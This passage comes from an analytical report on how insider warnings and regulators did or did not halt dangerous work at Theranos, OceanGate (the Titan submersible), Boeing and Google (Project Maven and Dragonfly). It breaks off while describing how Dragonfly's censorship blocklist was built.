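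The 2013 inspection had missed the Edison. Prosecutors said that Holmes sent the inspectors along a route that included only other makers' machines, and Shultz has said that the company locked laboratory doors during inspections. Inspectors also had less to find then, because Theranos first used the Edison on patients that November. But an inspector who relies on the laboratory for a tour can easily miss a room that a former employee could tell them about.

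A routine visit in 2015 might well have found the hematology faults. None of the twelve Edison tests was a hematology test, so the finding of immediate jeopardy concerned ordinary testing that any inspector would look at. But only 95 of more than 17,000 inspected laboratories had a deficiency of this kind in hematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. Theranos also had a chance to correct the faults and keep its certificate, and CMS imposed the sanctions largely because the company failed to do so.

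The complaint about proficiency testing looked the easiest to prove, but it apparently produced no result. Theranos said that CMS had made no finding of "cheating", and none of the five failed requirements was about proficiency testing. CMS did cite the lesser fault of poor follow-up on some proficiency results.

Cheung's letter probably mattered most for the Edison findings and the voided results, because inspectors who did not know about the device might not have asked for its quality-control records. However, her letter cannot be the reason Theranos stopped using the device. According to a company list dated 23 September 2015 (Theranos, 2015), ten of the twelve tests run on it had ended by 10 March 2015 and the last two ended on 25 June. The company called this a business decision connected with FDA rules and denied that it reflected on the device's accuracy. Rosendorff's resignation,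 the complaints inside the laboratory and the Journal's inquiries may all have contributed, but most of the tests had ended before Holmes and Balwani learned of the Journal's investigation that spring.

The longest avoidable delay came after New York forwarded the complaint to CMS in April 2014. Theranos began running five of the twelve tests on the Edison, including one for a pregnancy hormone, between that May and September.

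## OceanGate: a warning that changed nothing before the Titan was lost

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, built submersibles and sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported that its new vessel, the Titan, was not ready to carry people. The company fired him the next day. He complained to OSHA, which told the Coast Guard, but neither agency inspected the vessel. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck. All five people aboard died, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

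At Millstone and Theranos, complaints eventually reached a regulator that controlled a licence. The Titan had no licence or certificate, so a regulator had nothing to withdraw.

### The inspection report

Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the water pressure evenly. The Titan's passengers sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder, glued to titanium rings and closed by a titanium dome at each end. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in 2026, calls this use of carbon fibre novel. The material consists of layers of fibre set in resin. Gaps in the resin (voids) or separated layers (delamination) weaken it, and repeated dives can make these flaws worse.

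Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, had worked for OceanGate since 2015. He testified in 2024 that Rush had asked him to inspect the Titan, Good Morning America reported. In his report of 18 January 2018, an internal OceanGate (2018) document, he assessed the vessel part by part and left most items open. Some were small, such as missing bolts and parts held on with zip ties. He had also held a flame to a sample of the cabin floor for about three seconds, and it kept burning and gave off toxic fumes.

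The hull worried Lochridge more. A coating already covered the outside, so he could not examine it, but offcuts from the ends of the cylinder had visible voids and delamination. He wanted the hull and its glued joints to undergo non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden flaws without damaging the part, and he wanted the results before anyone dived in the Titan.

OceanGate planned to rely on acoustic monitoring instead. Sensors would pick up the sounds of damage as the hull came under pressure, and the company's engineer argued that this, along with gradually deeper test dives, would find problems better than a scan. But such sensors detect damage only as it happens, when people may already be thousands of metres down. Lochridge later argued in court that the warning might come only milliseconds before an implosion.

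The engineering director had also refused to show Lochridge the pressure-test records for the viewport, the acrylic window in the front dome. In emails to OSHA (2018), Lochridge wrote that the manufacturer had certified the window to 1,000 metres, but OceanGate intended to take it to 4,000. Water pressure rises in proportion to depth, so the window would bear about four times the certified load. He later added that the manufacturer had offered to build a window for 4,000 metres, but OceanGate had declined.

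The viewport claim was about as easy to check as the waiting times at Millstone, since an inspector only had to compare a certificate with a dive plan. The hull claim was harder to check. Flaws in the offcuts made flaws in the hull more likely but did not prove there were any, so Lochridge wanted the scan.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Rush and other managers met Lochridge on 19 January. According to OceanGate's later lawsuit, Rush asked Lochridge whether he could accept the company's plans for the Titan. Lochridge said he could not, and that he would not authorise any dive with people aboard without a scan. OceanGate said in the lawsuit that it dismissed him because of this position.

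In March OceanGate's lawyers sent him a draft of the lawsuit, and in late June they served it. They accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, partly by talking to OSHA. They also alleged fraud, claiming that he had "manufactured a reason to be fired" within weeks of getting the permanent US residence that OceanGate had paid for. The company wanted at least $23,767. It said that he was not an engineer and that nobody had asked him to do engineering work on the Titan.

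Lochridge also wrote to OSHA that OceanGate was threatening to accuse him of immigration fraud and to contact a former employer, his lenders and his ex-wife unless he paid the company, dropped his complaint and agreed to the destruction of his report.

OSHA's staff thought the lawsuit was probably retaliation. A government lawyer wrote that it seemed designed partly to discourage employees from contacting the agency, although some of the company's allegations made him hesitate. The investigator suspected that OceanGate wanted to force a settlement. Many US states let judges quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence critics, but Washington's supreme court struck down the state's law in 2015, and the legislature did not replace it until 2021.

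### What OSHA did with the complaint

Lochridge had filed his complaint on 6 February 2018. OSHA handled it under the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects maritime workers from retaliation, and first had to determine whether he was a seaman. The Act required OSHA to investigate why OceanGate had dismissed him, not whether the hull was strong enough.

The Coast Guard did have authority over vessels, and on 26 February the investigator sent it a copy of the complaint. His covering email mentioned retaliation but not the hull or the viewport. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), by a panel the service set up after the implosion, found no sign that anyone there had acted on the complaint. Lochridge never contacted the Coast Guard himself. OSHA had told him in March that it had notified the service, so he may have thought he didn't need to.

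Meanwhile OceanGate kept testing.

| 2018 | The complaint | The Titan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Lochridge files it on the 6th, and OSHA notifies the Coast Guard on the 26th | First dive with people aboard, to 3 metres, at Everett on the 12th |
| June | OceanGate serves its lawsuit on the 30th | Reaches 4,000 metres without a crew, in the Bahamas, on the 26th |
| August | On the 29th the investigator says that he has not started | A new series of dives with people aboard begins on the 1st |
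| December | OSHA closes the case on the 13th | Rush dives alone to 3,939 metres on the 12th |

The investigator later told the Marine Board that he had a large backlog. In October he asked for a transcript of the January meeting, which he called crucial, but on 24 November Lochridge wrote that he and OceanGate had settled. The company would end its lawsuit and he would drop his complaint. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Lochridge cited the emotional toll of the legal battle and the lack of progress on his case. OSHA insisted on an addendum stating that the settlement did not stop him from testifying truthfully to government investigators. Lochridge testified in September 2024, fifteen months after the implosion.

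OSHA also had a possible witness it apparently never used. Lochridge wrote in February that OceanGate's director of human resources had resigned over his dismissal and the same safety concerns, and that she was willing to talk.

### The experts' letter

Specialists outside the company were worried too. At a submersible conference in February 2018, they discussed what to do about OceanGate. Some suggested legal action, but the group settled on a polite letter urging Rush to put safety first and follow established industry practice. More than 20 people signed it. The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, did not formally send the letter because of its rules, but Rush received it and phoned the person who had started it.

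OceanGate did not change course. In a blog post the following year, it argued that outside certification would slow innovation and that operator error caused most accidents at sea. The company also accused Lochridge of instigating letters from the industry, which he denied.

The signatories had more expertise than anyone at OSHA who saw the complaint, but they had no power to stop the Titan. They addressed their letter to a man who had just fired an employee for making a similar argument. Sending a copy to the Coast Guard might have done more, because it would have shown the technical case to an agency that inspects vessels.

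### How another manager stopped the first hull

OceanGate did listen to one insider, its engineering director Tony Nissen, at least for a while. In April 2019 Rush took three passengers to 3,760 metres. One of them, the owner of another submersible, heard noises like gunshots and emailed Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. That spring Nissen refused to approve the Titanic dives. He had seen that the hull flexed too much and that its alarms indicated possible structural damage. His refusal forced Rush to schedule more test dives, according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

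On 29 May, during an inspection before one of these dives, a pilot shone a torch behind the cabin lining and found a crack. It ran about four feet along the hull and a third of the way around it. Another former manager said that Rush wanted to grind the crack out and dive again within three weeks. Nissen told the company that the hull could not be repaired safely, and OceanGate took it out of service.

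On this report's scale, that was a temporary halt. Nissen succeeded where Lochridge had failed, probably because Rush wanted his approval and because a visible crack was hard to dispute. His refusal may well have prevented an earlier disaster, because Rush might otherwise have taken the cracked hull to the Titanic that summer. But OceanGate did not tell its customers or any authority about the crack. It told customers that it had lost its support ship.

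OceanGate then built a second carbon-fibre hull and took it to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. By the 2023 season, the company had no engineering director.

### Why no authority stopped the dives

Ships are usually regulated by a flag state, the country that registers them, and many also have a classification society, a private body that checks their design and construction against published rules. The Titan had no flag state or classification society. OceanGate had said in its lawsuit that the Titan would be registered in the Bahamas, but it never was. The wreck of the Titanic lies in international waters, beyond Canada's 200-mile economic zone. The United Nations' shipping agency has guidelines for passenger submersibles, but they bind operators only where a country has written them into law.

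Canada had some opportunity to intervene because the expeditions left from St. John's, Newfoundland, with Canadian support ships. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the transport ministry knew about the Titan but never inspected it and did not know it was unregistered. Other Canadian departments had dealt with OceanGate since 2019, but the ministry had no process for getting information from them.

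American law was weak, but the Coast Guard had rules it could have tried to enforce against OceanGate if anyone there had been looking at the Titan. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and presented its dives as research, because research vessels face much lighter rules. The Marine Board rejected this description. It listed several violations that it would have referred for enforcement if the company had still been operating, including carrying a paying passenger without a Coast Guard certificate of inspection. Boat International reported from the hearings that Matthew McCoy, a former Coast Guard member who worked for OceanGate in 2017, had raised the missing certificate with Rush that year.

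### What the Marine Board concluded

In its August 2025 report, the board called the deaths preventable. It put most of the blame on OceanGate's engineering, but also named the company's "toxic workplace environment" as a primary cause, because OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It listed weak regulation as a contributing cause. If Rush had survived, the board would have recommended that the Justice Department consider a criminal case against him.

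The board called it a "missed opportunity" that OSHA failed to investigate in time and coordinated poorly with the Coast Guard. It wrote that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its dives to the Titanic. This is plausible, but only the Coast Guard could have made much difference. A prompt OSHA investigation might have won Lochridge compensation without changing the Titan. A Coast Guard inspector could have visited Everett while OceanGate was testing there, but the company moved the tests to the Bahamas in April 2018, about two months after the complaint.

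Lochridge had inspected the first hull, but the second one imploded, so he was not right about every detail of the vessel that sank. The board thought the failure probably began in a glued joint or in the carbon fibre near the front, and did not name the viewport as a likely starting point. But his main objection, that OceanGate was putting people in a hull without knowing its condition, applied to both hulls. Whittle and Sharp reported in *Titan sub's carbon fiber hull showed flaws dating to manufacturing process* that an engineer from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found wrinkles, porosity and voids in the second hull.

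The acoustic system's failure was more complicated than he had predicted. It did not work as intended on the final dive, but sensors had recorded a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, and the strain readings changed afterwards. OceanGate had almost a year's warning but kept using the hull. The NTSB (2025) also faulted the company's analysis of its sensor data. A scan in 2018 would not have detected damage that came later, but a manager with the authority to refuse dives might have helped.

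### Changes since the implosion

OceanGate has permanently stopped operating. The Marine Board reported that the Coast Guard and OSHA had already taken steps to coordinate better on complaints under the Seaman's Protection Act, and it recommended a formal agreement between them. gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* lists the board's other recommendations, which include mandatory classification for submersibles and a duty to send the Coast Guard dive and emergency plans before each operation. These could let the Coast Guard learn of a vessel like the Titan without a whistleblower. But the recommendations are not binding on their own, and in July 2026 the document library on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page still listed no final decision on them.

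Canada's transport ministry issued a bulletin in April 2026 with requirements for passenger submersibles, including a duty to report dives, but the ministry cannot enforce a bulletin. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada has recommended making the international guidelines compulsory for any submersible with people aboard that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. That rule would have covered the Titan on its last dive, because its support ship, the Polar Prince, was Canadian.

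## Boeing: hearings, audits and a production limit

OceanGate's submersible dived without a certificate, but every Boeing airliner needs one before an airline can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can withhold that certificate or ground every plane of a model within hours. Three Boeing employees, John Barnett, Ed Pierson and Sam Salehpour, warned of dangers, and investigators and legislators took up parts of what they reported. Boeing also had planes grounded or deliveries halted several times, but two crashes, a mid-air blowout and Boeing's own measurements explain those stops better than the three men's reports do.

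### Pierson and the 737 line

Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. Late parts caused a large backlog there in early 2018. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told a House committee that jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal number, planned overtime more than doubled, and quality problems increased by over 30%. Boeing still raised production from 47 to 52 planes a month in June 2018 and planned to reach 57 in 2019.

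On 9 June Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, and recommended shutting down the line so that workers could regroup and finish the planes safely. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before schedule. They met on 18 July and, according to Pierson, Campbell said he couldn't stop the line. Pierson said he had seen the military halt operations over less serious problems. Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired two weeks later.

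On 29 October a 737 MAX, the newest version of the plane, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. Boeing had built it at Renton that summer. Pierson wrote to the chief executive in December, spoke to the general counsel in January and wrote to the board in February. A company lawyer told him that Boeing's data showed no sign of hidden quality or safety problems. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Pierson turned to federal agencies only after that crash. The NTSB interviewed him in June but replied in August that his concerns fell outside its role in the crash investigations. The FAA treated his letter as a report to its safety hotline.

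After he testified, Boeing said in a statement that senior executives had assessed his concerns and that he had not identified any particular defect. It called the suggested link to the crashes "completely unfounded".

The evidence mostly supports Boeing's position on the crashes. In both, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Pierson reasonably asked why sensors on nearly new planes had failed. But mechanics had replaced the Lion Air plane's faulty sensor shortly before the crash,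 so the one that gave false readings on the last flight was not on the plane when it left Renton. Stopping the production line in June 2018 would also have left the software unchanged.

His description of the factory has better support. Boeing conceded in a statement that its leaders knew of "production challenges" on the 737 line in 2018, and FAA auditors later found many faults at Renton.

### Barnett and the lost parts

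Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that assembles the 787, a long-haul airliner. For his last two years there, he oversaw parts that did not meet specifications. Boeing's procedures required staff to mark these parts in red and keep them in a locked area so nobody would install them by mistake. Barnett said production workers had keys to the area and took what they needed.

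He complained to the FAA on 19 January 2017, and the agency had findings within about two months. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) reproduces the FAA's findings that Boeing staff had not followed the approved process for tracking the parts and that 53 were missing. Boeing had researched only 45 records by then, with 176 remaining. If the rest were similar, about 260 parts would have been missing in total.

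Barnett had less success with his other claims. He said that 75 of 300 emergency oxygen systems had failed a test and that managers had done nothing about it. The FAA could not substantiate the claim of inaction because Boeing had indicated it was working on the problem, according to the BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system*. Boeing admitted finding some oxygen bottles that did not deploy properly but said it had removed them before they reached any plane. Barnett also reported sharp titanium slivers falling onto wiring under the cabin floor. He said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Barnett on Why He Won’t Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner* that the FAA then checked ten planes and found slivers in all of them.

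Inspectors could check the claim about lost parts by comparing the records with what was on the shelves. It was much harder to find out whether any of the parts had been installed in a plane. Barnett said he had seen red-painted scrap on the production line, while insiders at the plant told the BBC that no such part could reach a finished aircraft. The FAA ordered Boeing to take remedial action, Boeing said it had fully resolved the findings, and production continued.

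Barnett's retaliation case against Boeing was still going seven years later, in March 2024, when he died by suicide on the morning he was due to give a third day of testimony. Boeing had denied harming his career and said he retired voluntarily.

### Salehpour and the fuselage gaps

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage from large carbon-composite sections. Small gaps are common where the sections meet, and workers fill them with thin pieces called shims. Boeing's limit for an unfilled gap is 0.005 inches, roughly the width of a human hair. If workers leave a larger gap unfilled, the fasteners pull the parts together, which puts extra stress on the joint and may weaken it over thousands of flights.

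Salehpour, a quality engineer, said that Boeing was using far too much force to close the gaps before measuring them. Force can make a gap look small enough to need no shim. Salehpour (2024), in *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour*, reported internal data on 28 planes showing that up to 98.7% of the oversized gaps in certain joints had no shims. He also cited a Boeing researcher's estimate that such treatment could shorten a plane's life from 53,400 flights to 11,800. A plane making two flights a day would take about 16 years to reach the lower figure, so a real weakness might not show for years.

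Salehpour first raised his concerns with managers in April 2021. He says they shortened one meeting, cancelled others and moved him to the 777 programme in 2022. Boeing denies that the transfer was retaliation. Salehpour later took his claims to the FAA and to a Senate subcommittee, where he testified on 17 April 2024. *Boeing defends 787, 777 against whistleblower charges* (Hamilton, 2024) reports that he recommended grounding every 787 until inspectors could check it.

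Boeing had already conceded that some gaps were too large. Its magazine article *Matters of Precision* (2022) describes out-of-tolerance joints that its staff found in 2020. The dispute was about how the gaps affected the plane. According to OPB's *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787* (2024), Boeing said that engineering analysis under FAA oversight had found no safety concern and that the planes would last for decades. The FAA opened an investigation but does not appear to have published a conclusion.

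The Senate subcommittee opened its inquiry in March 2024 to examine Salehpour's allegations, and more employees then contacted its staff. One of them, Sam Mohawk, who still worked at Renton, alleged that managers had moved dozens of badly stored parts out of sight before an FAA inspection in June 2023. The subcommittee also published details of FAA findings that the agency had kept private.

### What set off each stop

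| Stop | Trigger | Earlier insider reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 737 MAX grounding, March 2019 | Two crashes | Pierson to managers and the board |
| 787 delivery pauses, late 2020 and May 2021 to August 2022 | Gaps and other production faults | Barnett to the FAA about other faults; Salehpour to managers from April 2021 |
| Grounding of 171 737-9s, January 2024 | Door plug blowout | None known about the plug |
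| Limit of 38 737s a month, from January 2024 | The same blowout and the quality faults it exposed | Pierson to Congress about production rates |

Pierson told Boeing's board on 12 March 2019 that he would go to federal agencies, and the FAA grounded the MAX the next day. As far as the documents show, the timing was a coincidence. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and satellite tracking that the two crashes might share a cause, and does not mention an insider. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that about 40 other countries had already barred the plane, while the FAA had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe.

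The grounding lasted until November 2020. Boeing stopped the production line for several months that year, as Pierson had wanted, but it did so because it couldn't deliver the planes it was building.

The two pauses in 787 deliveries are harder to attribute. Michigan Public reported that regulators halted deliveries both times, but Boeing's magazine describes the first pause as the company's own decision after its staff measured the joints. Salehpour cannot have caused that pause, because it came before he first presented his concerns to managers. Shepardson and Johnson (2022) reported that Boeing suspended deliveries again in May 2021 after the FAA questioned its proposed inspection method. Salehpour had begun presenting his concerns a month earlier, but there is no evidence that his slides reached the FAA.

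According to Boeing's own magazine, ordinary quality staff measured a fault against a written limit and told managers, who stopped 787 deliveries. Successful internal reports like this rarely get public attention. If Boeing's account is right, these staff had more effect on deliveries than any of the three well-known whistleblowers, though the FAA was already watching the company closely after the MAX crashes.

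The cause of the 2024 measures is clearer. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. Citing the blowout, the FAA (2024) announced on 24 January that it would allow no increase in 737 MAX production until Boeing had fixed its quality-control problems.

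In testimony more than four years earlier, Pierson had asked Congress to make Boeing get FAA approval before raising production rates, and to put more FAA staff in its factories. The FAA did both in early 2024. It did not attribute either idea to him in its announcements, and the blowout alone would probably have prompted both steps.

### The oversight that followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and it required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. Pierson's email had featured in the House investigation that preceded the law. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, quoted the email in a letter to colleagues, alongside an internal survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. But Congress would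 very likely have passed a similar law without him, because the crashes had killed 346 people.

After the blowout, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing's Renton factory and Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737's fuselage. They gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual week or two. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that the audit found 97 alleged violations by Boeing. One mechanic measured a gap with a piece of ruler he kept in his wallet. He had used it for at least three years and said staff had told the company they lacked the right tool. The auditors also found weak control of scrapped parts, seven years after Barnett had reported a related problem at another factory.

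The Senate staff noted that several findings were consistent with what whistleblowers had described. This is evidence that the whistleblowers were accurate, but not that they led the auditors to the faults. Mohawk's formal complaint came in June 2024, four months after the audit ended.

The FAA then gave Boeing 90 days to write a corrective plan and began reviewing its progress every week, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). In a company survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

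The FAA also changed who certifies that a finished plane is safe to fly. It normally lets authorised Boeing employees issue the certificate, but it took back that job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, so its own inspectors had to approve each plane. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that quality findings over eight months were comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the whole job to Boeing on 20 July 2026. The comparison suggests that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the FAA's, although both could have missed the same faults.

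### How the limit rose

The limit of 38 planes a month had little direct effect at first. Boeing built far fewer than that in 2024, partly because a strike idled its factories for almost eight weeks, as Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported. It did not reach 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October and said its oversight of production would not change.

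In May 2026 the FAA approved a 737 MAX production rate of 47 a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing's chief executive said in October that stabilising production at 47 was taking longer than expected and that the company planned to reach 52 in the second half of 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). Boeing had previously made the same increase, from 47 to 52, in the month that Pierson sent his first email.

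In late 2026, the FAA's inspections and audits continue, but Boeing has regained most of its lost production and its power to issue airworthiness certificates. The extra controls lasted two to seven years, depending on the measure.

### Why the FAA chose oversight

The FAA had the power to stop Boeing for longer. An airline that defied the agency's 2019 order could lose its certificate, and Boeing could not deliver a new 737 MAX in 2024 without an FAA inspector's approval. Yet once inspectors had cleared the grounded planes, the agency let Boeing keep building while the company fixed problems throughout its factory.

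Cost partly explains why the FAA limited production instead of stopping it. Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers* reported that even the refusal to let production grow threatened airlines' and suppliers' plans. A full stop would have idled suppliers and made it harder for them to keep trained workers. The FAA had some reason to worry about losing those workers on safety grounds alone, because its auditors found that Boeing already had too few properly trained staff.

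Airlines also have few alternatives. Boeing's only major rival in large airliners is Airbus, and both have years of unfilled orders. An airline that has trained its pilots on the 737 cannot quickly replace its fleet. The owner of the Millstone reactors, by contrast, could buy electricity elsewhere when regulators kept them shut, though at a high price.

Some of the claims were easier for the FAA to check than others. Barnett reported missing parts, which violated a written rule, and the agency quickly confirmed the violation, but this did not identify a dangerous plane. Pierson described conditions that make mistakes more likely but did not name a faulty aircraft. Inspectors could measure the gaps Salehpour reported, but they needed stress tests and models to judge whether a gap shortened a plane's life, and most of those belonged to Boeing. Relying on Boeing's data makes it hard for the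 FAA to overrule Boeing's engineers.

Another explanation is that the FAA's approach was "reactive", as the Senate staff described it. The MAX case supports that description. After the first crash, the agency analyzed the danger from MCAS, but the planes kept flying until after the second. DeFazio raised the analysis at Pierson's hearing, KIRO 7 reported. The FAA's own analysis did not lead to a grounding, so a retired manager's letter about overtime and late parts had little chance of doing so.

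Still, grounding every 787 on Salehpour's evidence might have been a mistake. After the door plug blowout, inspectors knew which bolts to look for, and the first check took four to eight hours per plane. Salehpour said the damage he feared was generally invisible from the outside and affected more than 1,000 planes. The FAA would have had to ground them without a quick way to tell which were safe to fly again.

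## Google: two projects dropped after staff leaks and protest

In 2018 Google employees leaked details of two projects they thought the company should not be doing, and their colleagues protested. Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in military drone footage. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China. Google let the Maven contract lapse and later ended Dragonfly. No regulator ordered either step, and no agency could have halted these projects the way the FAA can ground a Boeing plane. The decision to stop was up to Google's managers, though employees could make the work harder to continue.

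### The drone contract

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in the project in a Gizmodo article, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that Maven's first aim was software that could detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. The software flagged images for a person to review. The military was reportedly using Maven against the Islamic State by December 2017.

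Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on an 18-month contract that ruled out press releases unless both companies agreed. According to internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million and was expected to grow to $250 million a year. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, warned that Google's role "will eventually get out" and suggested announcing it. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud unit's head scientist, called the subject "red meat to the media", and Google did not announce its role.

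When the news came out, Google said it was providing open-source software for unclassified data and "non-offensive uses only". Many of the employees who objected feared the military would use the flagged objects to choose targets. They were objecting to the purpose of the work, so unlike at Millstone, there was no claim for an inspector to confirm.

### The petition and the resignations

Most employees outside the cloud unit knew nothing about Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Discussion spread on a mailing list, and about a week later Gizmodo reported the story. The blog post and the leak were disclosures, but the petition that followed was dissent, since the contract was no longer a secret.

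Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, told them he would postpone the feature, although another source said only that the group got it scaled back. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that this refusal set off the larger protests.

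*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter against Maven by early April. The count later passed 4,000, and Firstpost gives a final figure of more than 4,600. About a dozen people resigned. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they could no longer in good faith recommend joining Google, and so saw little reason to stay.

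Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended the project at staff meetings and said the contract was worth only $9 million. After leaks contradicted her, she admitted the figure was wrong. She wrote that she had held back the correction because it would have leaked too and caused more bad press.

On 1 June she told staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The petition had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but Google planned to complete the remaining nine months.

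### Why Google let the contract lapse

The evidence that the protest ended Google's part in Maven is fairly strong. No accident preceded Google's decision. The leaked emails show that executives expected the work to grow, and a month after the story broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million, so it still wanted the work done. Greene could have told staff only that an 18-month pilot had ended, but she said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

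Still, Google gave up little money in the short run by stopping. Maven was a small deal, and cloud executives valued it mainly as a way into bigger ones. The biggest was JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) called Google a long shot for JEDI even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the older systems that government agencies prefer. Google pulled out of the bidding in October 2018. According to Fortune (2018), it said that it wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several companies and that it was not sure the contract would fit its new AI principles. Google also lacked security certificates that Amazon and Microsoft held. The principles may have given it a respectable reason to leave a contest it expected to lose. But the nine engineers had also refused to build part of what Google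 needed to compete.

The employees' protest probably threatened Google's ability to recruit and keep senior engineers more than its ability to staff Maven. Their leverage is usually attributed to scarcity, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that AI workers had bargaining power because demand for them was high and supply limited. But Google could probably have staffed Maven without the people who objected. The signatories made up about 5% of its full-time staff, and Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not technically hard, so other engineers could have built it. The threat to recruitment and retention depended on publicity. A company of Google's size would hardly have noticed a dozen quiet departures, but these employees were telling reporters why they had left.

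### The AI principles

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

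These rules may not have barred Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in a video is to save analysts' time. The company also interpreted the rules itself, and no outsider could enforce them. The organisers seem to have seen the problem. In a 1 June email to the petition's signatories, they celebrated the win but warned that employees must not be "cut out of the process" of governing the principles.

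In an early 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The company had therefore stopped building AI for Maven but still rented computers to the project.

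### Dragonfly and the leak

Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 in protest at censorship. In spring 2017 it began building a censored version, and it expanded the effort that December after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Chinese officials, Fortune (2018) reported. Google demonstrated an Android app to the Chinese government. The app would hide results about subjects such as political opposition and free speech, and block Wikipedia in every language, according to Fortune (2019).

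Few people inside Google knew about Dragonfly. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who worked on it before leaving in 2017, described extreme secrecy. The Intercept (2018) reported that Scott Beaumont, who led Google's business in China, and other executives shut security and privacy staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline a privacy review. At the start of August 2018, The Intercept published leaked details of the plan.

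### How the privacy team stopped the work

To build the censorship system, the engineers needed to know what people in China search for. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent users on to Baidu, the country's dominant search engine. Google apparently stored the queries before passing them on. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) explains how the engineers used them:

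1. They took sample queries from 265.com and looked at which websites Google would show in response.
2. A tool called BeaconTower checked whether China's national firewall blocked each site.
3. The blocked sites went onto a list of thousands, and Dragonfly removed them from its results.

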